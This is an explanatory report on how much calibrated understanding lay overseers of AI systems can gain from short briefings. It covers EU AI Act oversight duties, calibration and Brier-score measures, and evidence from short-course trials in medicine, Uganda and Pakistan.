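# How much calibrated understanding a lay overseer can gain in days of briefing

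## What is a lay overseer asked to do, and what would they need to know?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Engineers do some of this work, and people with no technical training do the rest. These include a caseworker who signs off a computer's recommendation, a hospital board that votes on buying a diagnostic tool, citizens a government invites to advise on AI policy, and a paid rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers. Each is a lay overseer, someone without expert training in a field or in AI who must approve, correct or stop an AI system or its outputs.

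A briefing is teaching that lasts from about an hour to about two weeks and prepares someone for a particular task. It is often all the preparation a lay overseer can get. This raises the questions of how much people can learn in that time and whether they can accurately judge how much they have learned. The second question matters because an overconfident overseer with a little knowledge may approve errors that a more hesitant person would have referred to a specialist.

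### Three jobs

Some lay overseers check single outputs. A recruiter, for example, decides whether to invite a candidate whom the software has matched to a vacancy. The recruiter can err by accepting a bad match, which researchers call overreliance, or by rejecting a good one. Knowing recruitment protects against both mistakes, provided the recruiter has the candidate's file and the time to read it. It also helps to know which applicants the software misjudges. If it treats parental leave as unemployment, a recruiter who knows that will check every CV with a gap more carefully.

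Boards, managers and citizens' panels more often have to decide whether a system may be used at all. The errors that matter to them may not be visible in any single case. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, distinguishes the risk a job-matching platform poses to an individual applicant from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination. In an invented example, a vendor reports that its hiring tool judged 950 of 1,000 test applicants correctly. Of the 50 errors, 30 affected the 100 applicants over the age of fifty. The tool is therefore 95% accurate overall but only 70% accurate for older applicants, and a board that hears only the first figure could approve it. Board members don't need to know how to program to avoid this mistake, but they do need to know what a test result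 leaves out, and to ask whom the vendor tested the tool on and how the errors were distributed among them.

Lay overseers also include people who judge answers for the companies that develop chatbots. A rater reads two replies to the same question and marks the better one. The company trains its model to produce more replies like the preferred ones, or uses the ratings to compare models. If one rater picks the worse answer through a random mistake, thousands of other ratings outweigh it. But if most raters share a bias, such as favouring the longer and more confident answer, training can pass that bias on to the model and so affect everyone who uses it. A rater needs to know enough about the subject to see which answer is right, or have some way to check, and needs the habit of giving little weight to polish. Lay raters will often have neither the knowledge nor a way to check, in which case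 the most useful thing they can report is that they cannot tell.

### Four things a briefing may give

Training can teach a lay overseer several different kinds of things. Consider a housing officer whose software reads applications and proposes who should get a flat first. After two days of teaching, she may have learned facts and vocabulary, and be able to explain what training data and false positives are. She may have become better at the task itself, so that she finds discrepancies when she compares an application with the software's summary. She may have learned where this AI fails, for example that it ignores the second page of scanned medical letters. She may also have learned her own limits, for example that she is good at catching a wrong income figure but little better than chance at judging whether a medical letter supports the claim.

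An officer can have some of these four without the others. She can pass a vocabulary quiz and still miss every discrepancy, or read files well but look in the wrong places because she has never heard of the missing second pages. Each of the four therefore needs its own test. A quiz can test her vocabulary, and planted errors can test her skill. To find out whether she knows where the AI fails, one would ask her to predict its mistakes before she sees them. To find out whether she knows her own limits, one would ask how sure she is of each verdict and compare her confidence with how often she is right.

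That last item is the difficult one for course designers. A lecturer can put the software's known failures on a slide, but not the limits of the people in the room, because those limits differ from person to person.

### What calibrated confidence is for

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If an overseer is calibrated, 80% of the verdicts she gives with 80% confidence are right. She is overconfident if her average confidence is higher than the share of verdicts she gets right.

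An overseer needs calibrated confidence because she has three options with each output: accept it, reject it, or call an expert. Suppose a wrong verdict costs ten times as much as a call, and the expert is always right. She should then call whenever the chance that she is wrong exceeds one in ten. When she feels 95% sure, she will not call. But if she is right only 80% of the time when she feels that sure, she should have called under the same rule, because each call she skips costs on average twice what the call would have cost.

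Underconfidence has a price as well. An officer who doubts every verdict will refer everything, and the expert ends up doing her job.

Besides calibration, an overseer needs discrimination, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each check 100 outputs and get 80 right, and each may refer up to 50 cases to an expert. A test of knowledge alone would give them the same mark. Anna is 80% sure every time, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her choose which cases to refer. If she picks 50 at random, she will catch about 10 of her 20 mistakes. Ben is certain about 50 cases and gets them all right. He is 60% sure about the other 50 and gets 30 right, so by referring those 50 he catches all 20 of his mistakes. Clara is 95% sure of everything, refers nothing, and catches none of her 20 mistakes.

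### What EU law requires

The European Union wrote some of these needs into law in its AI Act of 2024. The Act places duties on providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. These requirements include knowledge of where the AI fails and some skill at the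 task, but they cover knowledge of one's own limits only in general terms. An officer may know that people trust machines too readily and still not know in which cases she does so herself.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work. How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses one false match in five, only one in 25 gets past both. But if the same briefing left them prone to the same mistakes, the figure may still be one in five.

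The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 sets no minimum hours of training and no test of competence.

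Article 4 applies much more widely, to providers and deployers of AI systems at every level of risk. It concerns AI literacy, meaning general knowledge of how AI systems work, what they do well and where they fail. From February 2025 it required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff (quoted in Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026, *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". It also added that organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the recitals, the change was made because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms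 in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

The change is larger than it looks, because the old duty referred to a result, however vague, while the new one concerns effort. An employer could apparently satisfy it with a sensible course from which a particular employee learned nothing. Employers still face some pressure from elsewhere. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in its guidance *AI literacy* that Article 4 requires neither standardised training nor a certificate, but warns that a lack of literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results. It recommends that organisations keep records of their measures and evaluate them regularly.

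The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 are part of the Act but do not yet bind anyone, although Velasco and colleagues tell firms that the training and oversight duties for high-risk systems "remain in force".

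These articles also leave out two of the three jobs. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the Act's idea of oversight is narrow, since oversight takes place while the system is in use and the overseer must be able to intervene. The recruiter who checks matches fits that description, but a citizens' panel that debates whether a city should buy the software does not, and neither does a rater whose judgments shape a model before its release.

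### What researchers think makes oversight effective

The Dagstuhl seminar brought together about thirty specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law for five days. Langer and colleagues define oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. They add that how much is sufficient is partly a value judgment that the law cannot settle alone. In their account, whether oversight works depends on four properties of the overseer: epistemic access (she can find out what matters about the situation), causal power (she can change what happens), self-control, and "fitting intentions" (roughly, the will to do the job for its proper purpose).

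A briefing mainly improves epistemic access. It may also improve intentions a little, if it persuades people that the job matters, but it cannot supply causal power. One group at the seminar illustrated this with a plot for a dystopian television episode, in which a border agent's work shrinks to a formality despite new rules meant to keep humans responsible. More training would not have helped him. The working group on definitions therefore treats training as one necessary condition for effective oversight, alongside technical design and the organisation around the overseer, and regards the human check as the last layer of protection after other safeguards.

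Teaching alone does not provide even epistemic access. Another working group considered a remote operator who looks after a fleet of self-driving cars and takes over when one signals trouble. Before taking over, the operator needs to know the type of vehicle, where it is, why it needs help and what the options are. No course can convey these details in advance, so they have to be on the screen. Some of what a lay overseer lacks may therefore be easier to fix with a better display than with a third day in a classroom.

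All this is expert opinion, which the seminar did not test by experiment. For evaluation, the participants proposed measuring how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs, how the AI performs with and without oversight, and what overseers know about the subject, the model and their task. These are good measures, but the examples do not include how well an overseer's confidence matches her accuracy.

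### Why the evidence is indirect

An ideal study would recruit several hundred people without technical training and brief a randomly chosen half of them for several days. It would then show everyone the same outputs from an AI system, some of them wrong, and ask each person to judge each output and say how confident they are. Few researchers have tried anything close to this.

Part of the explanation is that hardly anyone is required to find out. Even under the older, stricter Article 4, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, advised that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, achieves Article 4's original aims. They give three reasons. Employers want staff to be productive with AI, so they train them for that and not to notice when it misleads them. Nobody checks the quality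 of the courses on the market. Suitable tests are also scarce, because the validated ones were built for students and the general public. Their framework would have organisations document a competence assessment for everyone who oversees a high-risk system, but there is no validated way to do this yet.

The study is also hard to run. It takes days of each participant's time, and the researchers must know the right answer to every item, which is difficult in fields where the AI outperforms the people who check it. Models also change quickly, so a list of failures that participants learned may be wrong a few months later.

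Related research has to fill the gap. Studies of short courses show how much people can learn in days, mostly about subjects other than AI. Work on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the claim that the worst performers also judge their own performance worst, compares people's estimates of their scores with their actual scores, and experiments with beginners track how confidence changes with experience. Calibration training is directly relevant to the skill that Clara lacked, although its exercises usually tell people soon afterwards whether they were right, and an overseer may never find out. In deliberative polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, brief them, have them discuss the issues for a day or more and survey them again. These polls do brief lay people, but they mostly measure opinions and factual knowledge, and seldom the ability to catch an error. Research on scalable oversight,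 the search for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI, does measure how often non-experts make mistakes when judging AI answers, but those judges have usually had little or no briefing.

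## How can we tell whether someone's confidence is earned?

An examiner cannot tell from a single verdict whether someone is well calibrated. A caseworker who is 90% sure and wrong may still be well calibrated, because she should be wrong in about one in ten such cases. The examiner needs many verdicts, a number for how sure she was of each, and the right answers. The examiner can then check how often she was right at each level of confidence, and whether she was more confident in the verdicts she got right than in those she got wrong. Weather forecasters and experimental psychologists developed most of these methods.

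### From a curve to an average

Suppose Dora judges whether each of 100 AI answers is correct and states her confidence in each verdict. She states 90% confidence in 60 of her verdicts, and 42 of those are right. She states 60% confidence in the other 40, and 24 of those are right.

A calibration curve plots stated confidence along the bottom of a chart and the share of right verdicts up the side. A perfectly calibrated person's points all lie on the diagonal. When Dora says 60%, she is right 60% of the time, which is on the diagonal. When she says 90%, she is right only 70% of the time, which is 20 percentage points below it, so she is overconfident only in the verdicts she feels sure about.

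Many people are overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, gave 71 people 200 general-knowledge questions with two options each, and asked for a probability from 50% to 100% with every answer. When they claimed complete certainty, the men were right 84% of the time and the women 81%. About half the participants had first read three pages explaining probability and calibration, but they did no better than those given short instructions, so the overconfidence probably wasn't a simple misunderstanding of the scale.

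The usual summary is a single figure for overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Dora's average confidence is 78% and her accuracy is 66%, so she is overconfident by 12 points. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants were overconfident by an average of 10 points.

An overconfidence score can be zero even when someone is miscalibrated, because excessive doubt on some answers cancels excessive certainty on others. In their longer instructions, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described an imaginary respondent called Baruch, who is right on 60% of the answers he rates as 50% likely to be correct, but on only 80% of those he calls certain. Over 100 answers, his average confidence and his accuracy are both 72%, so his overconfidence is zero. An overseer like Baruch would refer some cases she could have handled herself and approve others that she should have referred.

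### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Squaring keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. When Dora says 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. When she says 60%, it is 0.16 or 0.36. Her score over all 100 answers is 0.246, and her 18 mistakes at 90% account for more than half of it. That is barely better than the 0.25 she would score by saying 50% every time, which would convey no information.

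Published scores do not always use this scale. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) adds the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles the score for a two-option question. Some authors also reverse the sign so that higher is better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes.

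In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out the formula for each part.

Uncertainty is the share of right verdicts multiplied by the share of wrong ones. For Dora that is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. She would get this score if she stated her overall accuracy every time.

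Reliability measures calibration error. For each confidence level Dora used, we square the gap between that level and the share of those verdicts that were right. We then weight each squared gap by how often she used the level and add the results. Her reliability is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0.024. The name is confusing because a higher value means worse calibration. Merkle and Hartman suggest calling it miscalibration.

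Resolution is the formal measure of discrimination. It uses the gap between the share right at each confidence level and the overall share right, squared and weighted as before. For Dora this is 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.66)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.66)² = 0.0024. Higher is better, and the maximum equals the uncertainty, 0.2244. Dora's score is about 1% of that maximum, so her confidence hardly separates her right verdicts from her wrong ones.

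Now compare her with Emil, who is also right on 66 answers but says "66%" every time.

| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Average confidence | 78% | 66% |
| Overconfidence | 12 points | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2244 | 0.2244 |
| Resolution | 0.0024 | 0 |
| Reliability (calibration error) | 0.024 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.2244 |

Emil has the better score and perfect calibration, but neither he nor Anna, who was 80% sure of every verdict, can say which answers to send to an expert. Bröcker (2008) observes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that reliable forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to carry any information.

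Whether Emil or Dora is the better overseer depends on how many cases the expert can take. Suppose again that a wrong verdict costs ten times as much as a call to an expert who is always right. Emil knows that he is wrong a third of the time, so he refers all 100 cases, at a cost of 100 calls. Dora trusts the verdicts she is 90% sure of and refers only the other 40. She lets 18 mistakes through, which brings her total cost to the equivalent of 220 calls. But if the expert has time for only 40 cases, Emil has to pick them at random and will catch about 14 of his 34 mistakes, while Dora will catch 16 of hers by referring the 40 cases she doubts.

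Dora's fault is also easier to repair. Zhu and Ebert, who write about checking weather forecasts, explain that a statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. If Dora's manager learns to read her "90%" as 70%, her calibration error disappears and her score falls to 0.222, slightly better than Emil's. The manager can't use such a correction to find out which of Emil's verdicts are wrong. But correcting Dora's confidence requires a record of her past verdicts on similar material, and a newly briefed overseer won't have one.

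Dora is stating the probability that her own verdict is right, so her uncertainty term depends on her skill, unlike in weather forecasting, where the forecaster doesn't affect how often it rains. If she were right 95% of the time, the term would fall from 0.2244 to 0.0475. A course could therefore lower people's Brier scores just by making them better at the task, even if it taught them nothing about their own limits.

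*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps to measure calibration and resolution separately. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. On the first 100 pictures, they classified roughly 70% correctly. Their calibration error averaged about 0.065. Their resolution, which measures how well their probabilities separated blasts from other cells, averaged between 0.047 and 0.059 out of a possible 0.25. One group then practised with an AI that gave cautious probabilities. When they later worked without it, they were more cautious in general and their calibration error had fallen to 0.041, but the researchers found no clear evidence that their resolution had improved more than that of the other groups.

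Reliability and resolution together don't fully determine how useful someone's judgments are. Hegeman and colleagues construct two imaginary judges with perfect calibration and identical resolution. The first is certain about a third of the cells and says 50% for the rest. The second says either 21% or 79% every time. By the researchers' measure, the first judge is more useful to a clinician who intervenes at any probability above 25%, while the second is more useful to one who intervenes only above 50%. An examiner therefore also needs to know at what probability the overseer is supposed to act.

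If Dora gave a different number for each of 100 verdicts, each level of confidence would contain a single verdict, either right or wrong, and her resolution would look perfect. Analysts avoid this by pooling similar numbers, but the result then depends partly on how they pool them. Merkle and Hartman also warn that the estimated parts are biased and that their size is hard to interpret, which is one reason the number of items matters in a qualifying test.

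### Too sure of an answer, a score or a rank

Dora's 12 points come from her confidence in single answers. She might also misjudge her total score, or how she compares with her colleagues. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, overplacement is thinking you did better relative to others than you did, and overprecision is being too certain that a belief is accurate.

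In one study, 82 students each took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions. After each quiz, they estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, they got an average of 0.7 questions right and thought they had got 1.5, but underrated themselves relative to the other person by 1.4 questions. On the easy quizzes, they got 8.9 right and thought they had got 8.6, but overrated themselves relative to the other person by half a question.

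Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know only roughly how they did, and even less about how others did. Their guesses about both scores therefore stay close to what they expected beforehand, about five out of ten, and their guesses about others stay closer. On a hard quiz, this leads people to overestimate their own scores and to overestimate others' scores even more.

Similarly, after a briefing on a difficult subject, a hospital board member could easily be convinced that everyone else in the room understood more and still expect to catch far more errors than she will. She would appear modest on a questionnaire that covered only how she compared with the others. The quartile charts behind the Dunning-Kruger effect also use people's estimates of their score or rank, not their confidence in single answers.

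Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. The students assigned probabilities to the possible scores, and the ranges that should have contained the true score about 90% of the time contained it 73% of the time. Seeing the questions helped a good deal, raising the figure from 55% before the quiz to 86% afterwards.

Moore and Healy point out that overestimation and overprecision can't be separated when people rate their confidence in single two-option answers, as Dora did. If she is too sure that an answer is right, she is also overestimating how well she did on it. A simple addition would be to ask her at the end how many of the 100 she thinks she got right. If she said 66, she would be right about her total, despite having been too sure of individual verdicts. Her manager could use the total to decide how much work to give her, but she needs accurate confidence in each case to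 decide what to refer.

A poster by Li (2024) suggests that a general questionnaire given before the briefing would not identify overconfident people well. Li compared people's overconfidence in forecasting baseball, solving reasoning puzzles and guessing weights, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable across tasks. An examiner who wants to know how well an overseer judges her own verdicts on benefit claims should therefore test her on benefit claims.

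### Getting an honest number

All these measures assume that people state what they believe. Suppose Dora is 70% sure of a verdict, and her employer charges her a penalty equal to the absolute difference between her stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. She can expect to lose 0.42 if she says 70% but only 0.30 if she says 100%, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

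Squaring the gap removes that reason. If she believes 70% and says so, her expected penalty is now 0.21, against 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for saying 50%. In general, if she believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Her answer doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if she states what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

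People don't always respond to such a rule as the algebra implies. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) tested a popular version in which a better score gives a better chance of winning a prize. When participants had full information about the incentives, more than 40% of their reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. They told the truth most often when the researchers withheld the numbers behind the incentives. In the *American Economic Review* version, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) add that the errors tended towards the centre of the scale. In a test of overseers, that bias would make someone like Dora look better calibrated than she is, because she might feel 90% sure but report 75%.

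An employer may not need a payment scheme. Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared several schemes with simply asking people online. According to a summary on a research blog, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the schemes' theoretical advantages did not always lead to better data. If there is a reward, it seems safest to tell people that honest answers pay best and leave out the formula. Moore and Healy gave their students both that assurance and the formula, while Hegeman and colleagues explained their bonus only in words before the test.

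### Separating self-knowledge from skill

Resolution can mislead as a measure of whether a briefing improved metacognition, people's judgment of how good their own judgment is, because confidence tends to track accuracy better on easier tasks. If a briefing makes the task easier for someone, her resolution may rise even though she is no better at judging her own judgment.

*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) introduces meta-d' (pronounced "meta-d-prime"), a measure of how well someone's confidence distinguishes her right judgments from her wrong ones. It builds on d', a standard measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of cases apart, such as correct and incorrect AI answers. An overseer with a d' of 0 can't tell them apart. If half the answers are wrong and she doesn't lean towards either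 verdict, she judges about 69% of them correctly with a d' of 1 and about 84% with a d' of 2.

To calculate meta-d', the analyst looks at how often she was highly confident when right and how often when wrong, then works out what d' someone with ideal self-knowledge would need to produce the same pattern. The result is in the same units as d', so the two are easy to compare. Guggenmos explains that they are equal if her confidence makes the best possible use of what she can perceive, and that meta-d' is lower the further her confidence falls short of that. Dividing meta-d' by d' gives a ratio that adjusts for her skill.

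Before a briefing, an overseer might have a d' of 1 and a meta-d' of 0.8, a ratio of 0.8. Afterwards, her d' is 2 and her meta-d' is 1.2, a ratio of 0.6. Her confidence has become a better guide to her mistakes, which helps her manager decide which verdicts an expert should check. But the course's designer would want to know that it has not kept up with her skill, because this means the improvement came from practice at the task and the lesson on knowing one's limits probably achieved little.

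Meta-d' cannot replace a calibration test because it is designed to ignore the general level of confidence, a property that Rahnev (2024) counts as a strength in a review of such measures. An overseer who says she is 99% sure when she is right and 95% sure when she is wrong may therefore score very well on it. But if she were told to call an expert whenever she was less than 90% sure, she would never call one.

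### Measuring what a briefing taught

Giving people the same quiz before and after a briefing and subtracting the scores can mismeasure what they learned, for several reasons. The first is lucky guesses. Suppose a quiz has 20 questions with four options each. Before the briefing, a participant knows 4 answers and guesses the other 16, getting 4 right by luck, for a score of 8. Afterwards he knows 12 and guesses 8, getting 2 right, for a score of 14. He has learned 8 answers, but his score has risen by only 6 because he made fewer lucky guesses the second time.

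The standard correction subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, which recovers the true figures of 4 and 12. It assumes that every wrong answer was a blind guess. A participant who can rule out two of the options will guess correctly more often than the correction allows for, and one who holds a false belief will answer wrongly without guessing.

Test designers often add a "don't know" option to discourage guessing, but people differ in how willing they are to guess, and a briefing may change that. Suppose a participant ticks "don't know" on the 16 questions he can't answer before the briefing, and scores 4. The briefing teaches him none of the answers but makes him bolder, so afterwards he guesses on all 16 and scores 8. This is a particular danger for research on overseers, because a test should detect when confidence has increased without knowledge, and here the higher score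 makes that increase look like learning.

Asking for a probability with every answer avoids much of this. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's instructions describe Paul, who gets 72 of 100 two-option questions right. He gives 30 of his answers a probability of 50%, and 15 of those are right. An ordinary quiz would give him credit for those 15 guesses. The same method separates ignorance from false belief. An overseer who is wrong at 50% confidence knows to ask for help, but one who is wrong at 100% sees no reason to.

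An easier approach is to ask people how much they learned, as many course evaluation forms do. But someone who rated her understanding of AI at 6 out of 10 before a course may rate it at 5 afterwards because she has discovered how much there is to know. An entertaining lecturer could also raise her rating without teaching her anything. Asking people to estimate their score on a specific test is better, but they can still be badly wrong. Moore and Healy's students could tell hard quizzes from easy ones, yet on the hard ones they thought they had got about twice as many questions right as they had. Self-ratings are useful as a measure of confidence to compare with test scores, but they should not replace those scores.

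Even a well-designed test needs a comparison group. In the blood cell experiment, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points in all three groups, whatever kind of AI prediction they had seen. A researcher who followed only the cautious AI's group might have attributed the whole increase to its probabilities. Hegeman and colleagues compared the changes across groups and found no evidence of a difference. The equivalent for a briefing is to test some people twice without briefing them in between.

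The last difficulty is that if a quiz is too easy for some of the people who take it, their gains can misrank who learned most. Suppose a quiz covers ten basic facts. A newcomer knows 4 of them before a weekend of briefings and 8 afterwards, and learns 10 facts in all. A well-read participant starts with 9 and ends with 10. Her background helps her follow the talks more easily, and she learns 30 facts, but 29 of them are not on the quiz. She gains one point and the newcomer gains four, although she learned three times as much. Their final scores rank them correctly, but final scores can mislead too. If the well-read participant had already known almost everything the speakers said, she might have learned only one fact and still finished ahead of the newcomer.

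The quiz needs enough hard questions for well-informed participants to improve their scores too. Otherwise, a researcher can't tell who learned most, or whether those people are also the ones whose confidence changed. To measure how much the briefing taught the group as a whole, the researcher still needs to test participants beforehand and compare them with people who received no briefing.

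## How much can non-experts learn in a few days?

Some of the most careful tests of short courses come from evidence-based medicine, which teaches people to read research critically before relying on a treatment or diagnostic test. They learn to check, for example, whether a trial compared similar patients and how often a scan gives a false alarm. A hospital board needs much the same skills to judge a vendor's claim of 95% accuracy.

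### Three days of evidence-based medicine

*Do short courses in evidence based medicine improve knowledge and skills?* (Fritsche et al., 2002) tested doctors in Germany before and after a three-day course. The doctors spent 22 hours in small groups, where two tutors took them through patient cases and the relevant studies, and 5 hours in lectures. Their average score on the Berlin questionnaire, which has 15 multiple-choice questions on applying concepts to new cases, rose from 6.3 to 9.9. Medical students scored a little over 4 on the same test and experts about 12, so the course closed roughly 60% of the gap between the doctors and the experts.

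Familiarity with the test probably doesn't explain the gain, because experts and students who took it twice without a course did not improve. But the averages before and after the courses come from partly different groups of people. Fritsche and colleagues collected 144 questionnaires before and 176 after, and only 121 doctors completed both.

The comparison with experts also makes the course look more effective than it was. Experienced teachers of the subject based the test questions on topics from a published curriculum, which the course taught. *Assessing competency in Evidence Based Practice* adds that the Berlin test covers only the appraisal of studies, one of the four main steps in using evidence. A doctor could score 10 and still be poor at finding the right study or applying it to a patient.

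Later results were more modest. When researchers gave the same questionnaire to 420 health professionals before and after courses at 15 centres in Europe and North America, the average score rose by only 1.4 points from a baseline of 7.5. People gained more on courses that required active participation, had a separate session on statistics, covered fewer topics and had less teaching time. Nobody assigned the course lengths at random, and the shorter courses may have been better focused, so the results don't show that more teaching does harm. But they suggest that a third day filled with extra topics may add little.

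Clinicians improved more than average, while administrators and public health professionals improved less. This is discouraging for a hospital board, whose members have more in common with the administrators.

Some of what such courses teach is directly useful to an overseer. *Effectiveness of a short-course in improving knowledge and skills on evidence-based practice* (Argimon-Pallàs, Flores-Mateo and colleagues, 2011) reports on 152 trainee family doctors in Catalonia who received four half-days of teaching. Their average score rose by 47.7 points on a test scored out of 212. They improved markedly on calculations such as sensitivity, the share of sick people a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An overseer needs both numbers to compare diagnostic AI tools. But the study had no comparison group, and the trainees had already finished medical school.

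### Pupils, teachers and parents in Uganda

Two linked trials in Uganda tested similar teaching on people without medical training. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020) randomly chose 60 of 120 primary schools to teach pupils, mostly aged 10 to 12, how to judge claims about treatments. The teachers attended a two-day workshop, then taught nine 80-minute lessons, 12 hours in all, from a textbook built around a comic story. The lessons covered 12 principles, including that one person's experience is poor evidence that a treatment works.

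Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues assigned 675 parents to hear either a podcast about nine such principles or ordinary health announcements (*Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*, 2020). Research assistants visited each parent weekly for seven to ten weeks and played two episodes per visit. Nearly half the parents had no more than primary education.

Everyone took a multiple-choice test soon after the teaching ended and again a year later. Guessing would give a score of 39% on the version for children and teachers and 37% on the parents' version.

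| Average score | Soon after: taught | Soon after: untaught | A year later: taught | A year later: untaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 62.4% | 43.1% | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| Teachers | 84.6% | 66.7% | 86.2% | 68.5% |
| Parents | 67.8% | 52.4% | 58.9% | 52.6% |

The teachers' results are the most relevant to briefings, because the teachers were adults who received two days of instruction for a particular task. Most had a certificate or diploma, and few had a university degree. At the end of term, 72% of the trained teachers answered at least 20 of the 24 questions correctly, against 15% of teachers in the other schools. A year later the figures were 68% and 22%. But the trained teachers had also spent a term explaining the material to children, so their results reflect both the instruction and weeks of using it.

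The children's results varied widely between principles. A year after 12 hours of lessons, 54% of the taught children correctly answered both questions about whether a long-used treatment must be safe, compared with 26% of the others. Only 29% got both questions right on the principle that a fair comparison needs similar groups, compared with 12% of the others. Most of the taught children had not mastered this second principle, and a board needs a version of it when it asks whom a vendor tested its tool on.

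The children's results also depend on who took the second test. In the schools that taught the lessons, 62% of pupils took it, compared with 45% in the others. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the missing pupils, the gap between the groups shrinks from 16.7 points to 6.4.

Parents forgot much more than teachers or children. Semakula and colleagues calculate that parents retained 71% of their ability, after adjusting for lucky guesses, but that figure includes what they would have known without the podcast. Their advantage over parents who heard only announcements fell from 15.5 points to 6.7 over the year, so about 43% of the podcast's effect remained. By the same measure, the children kept 84%, and the loss was mainly due to the untaught children partly catching up.

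Semakula and colleagues suggest that more active practice would have helped the parents, who mostly listened, while the children had exercises and classroom activities. That fits the finding that doctors learn more when a course makes them take part. We can't tell from the trials whether the suggestion is right, because the parents and children also differed in age and in what they were taught. In Rwanda, ten 40-minute lessons had a lasting effect on secondary school students, although about half still failed a similar test a year later. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that 50.5% of students who had the lessons passed, compared with 19.5% of those who didn't.

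### Officials in Pakistan

A citizens' panel or city official deciding whether an AI system may be used at all needs to judge evidence about policies. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) tested whether about 200 newly recruited senior officials in Pakistan, whom the paper calls deputy ministers, could learn to do this. A lottery gave each official either *Mastering 'Metrics*, an undergraduate introduction to methods for separating cause from correlation, or a self-help book.

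The officials had a month to write two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising their book and one applying it to their job. The best essays won vouchers, and the grades went on the officials' records. Four months after the books went out, each group met online for presentations, a half-hour lecture by one of its book's authors and a half-hour discussion. The programme may have taken each official several days in total, spread over months.

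Officials who had studied causal methods later scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher in the training academy's public policy assessment and 0.8 higher in research methods. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.8 would put an average official above roughly 79% of the comparison group. The academy set these assessments, which makes it less likely that the officials were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But each assessment came at the end of an eight-week course that both groups attended, so the book may have worked partly by helping people learn more from that course.

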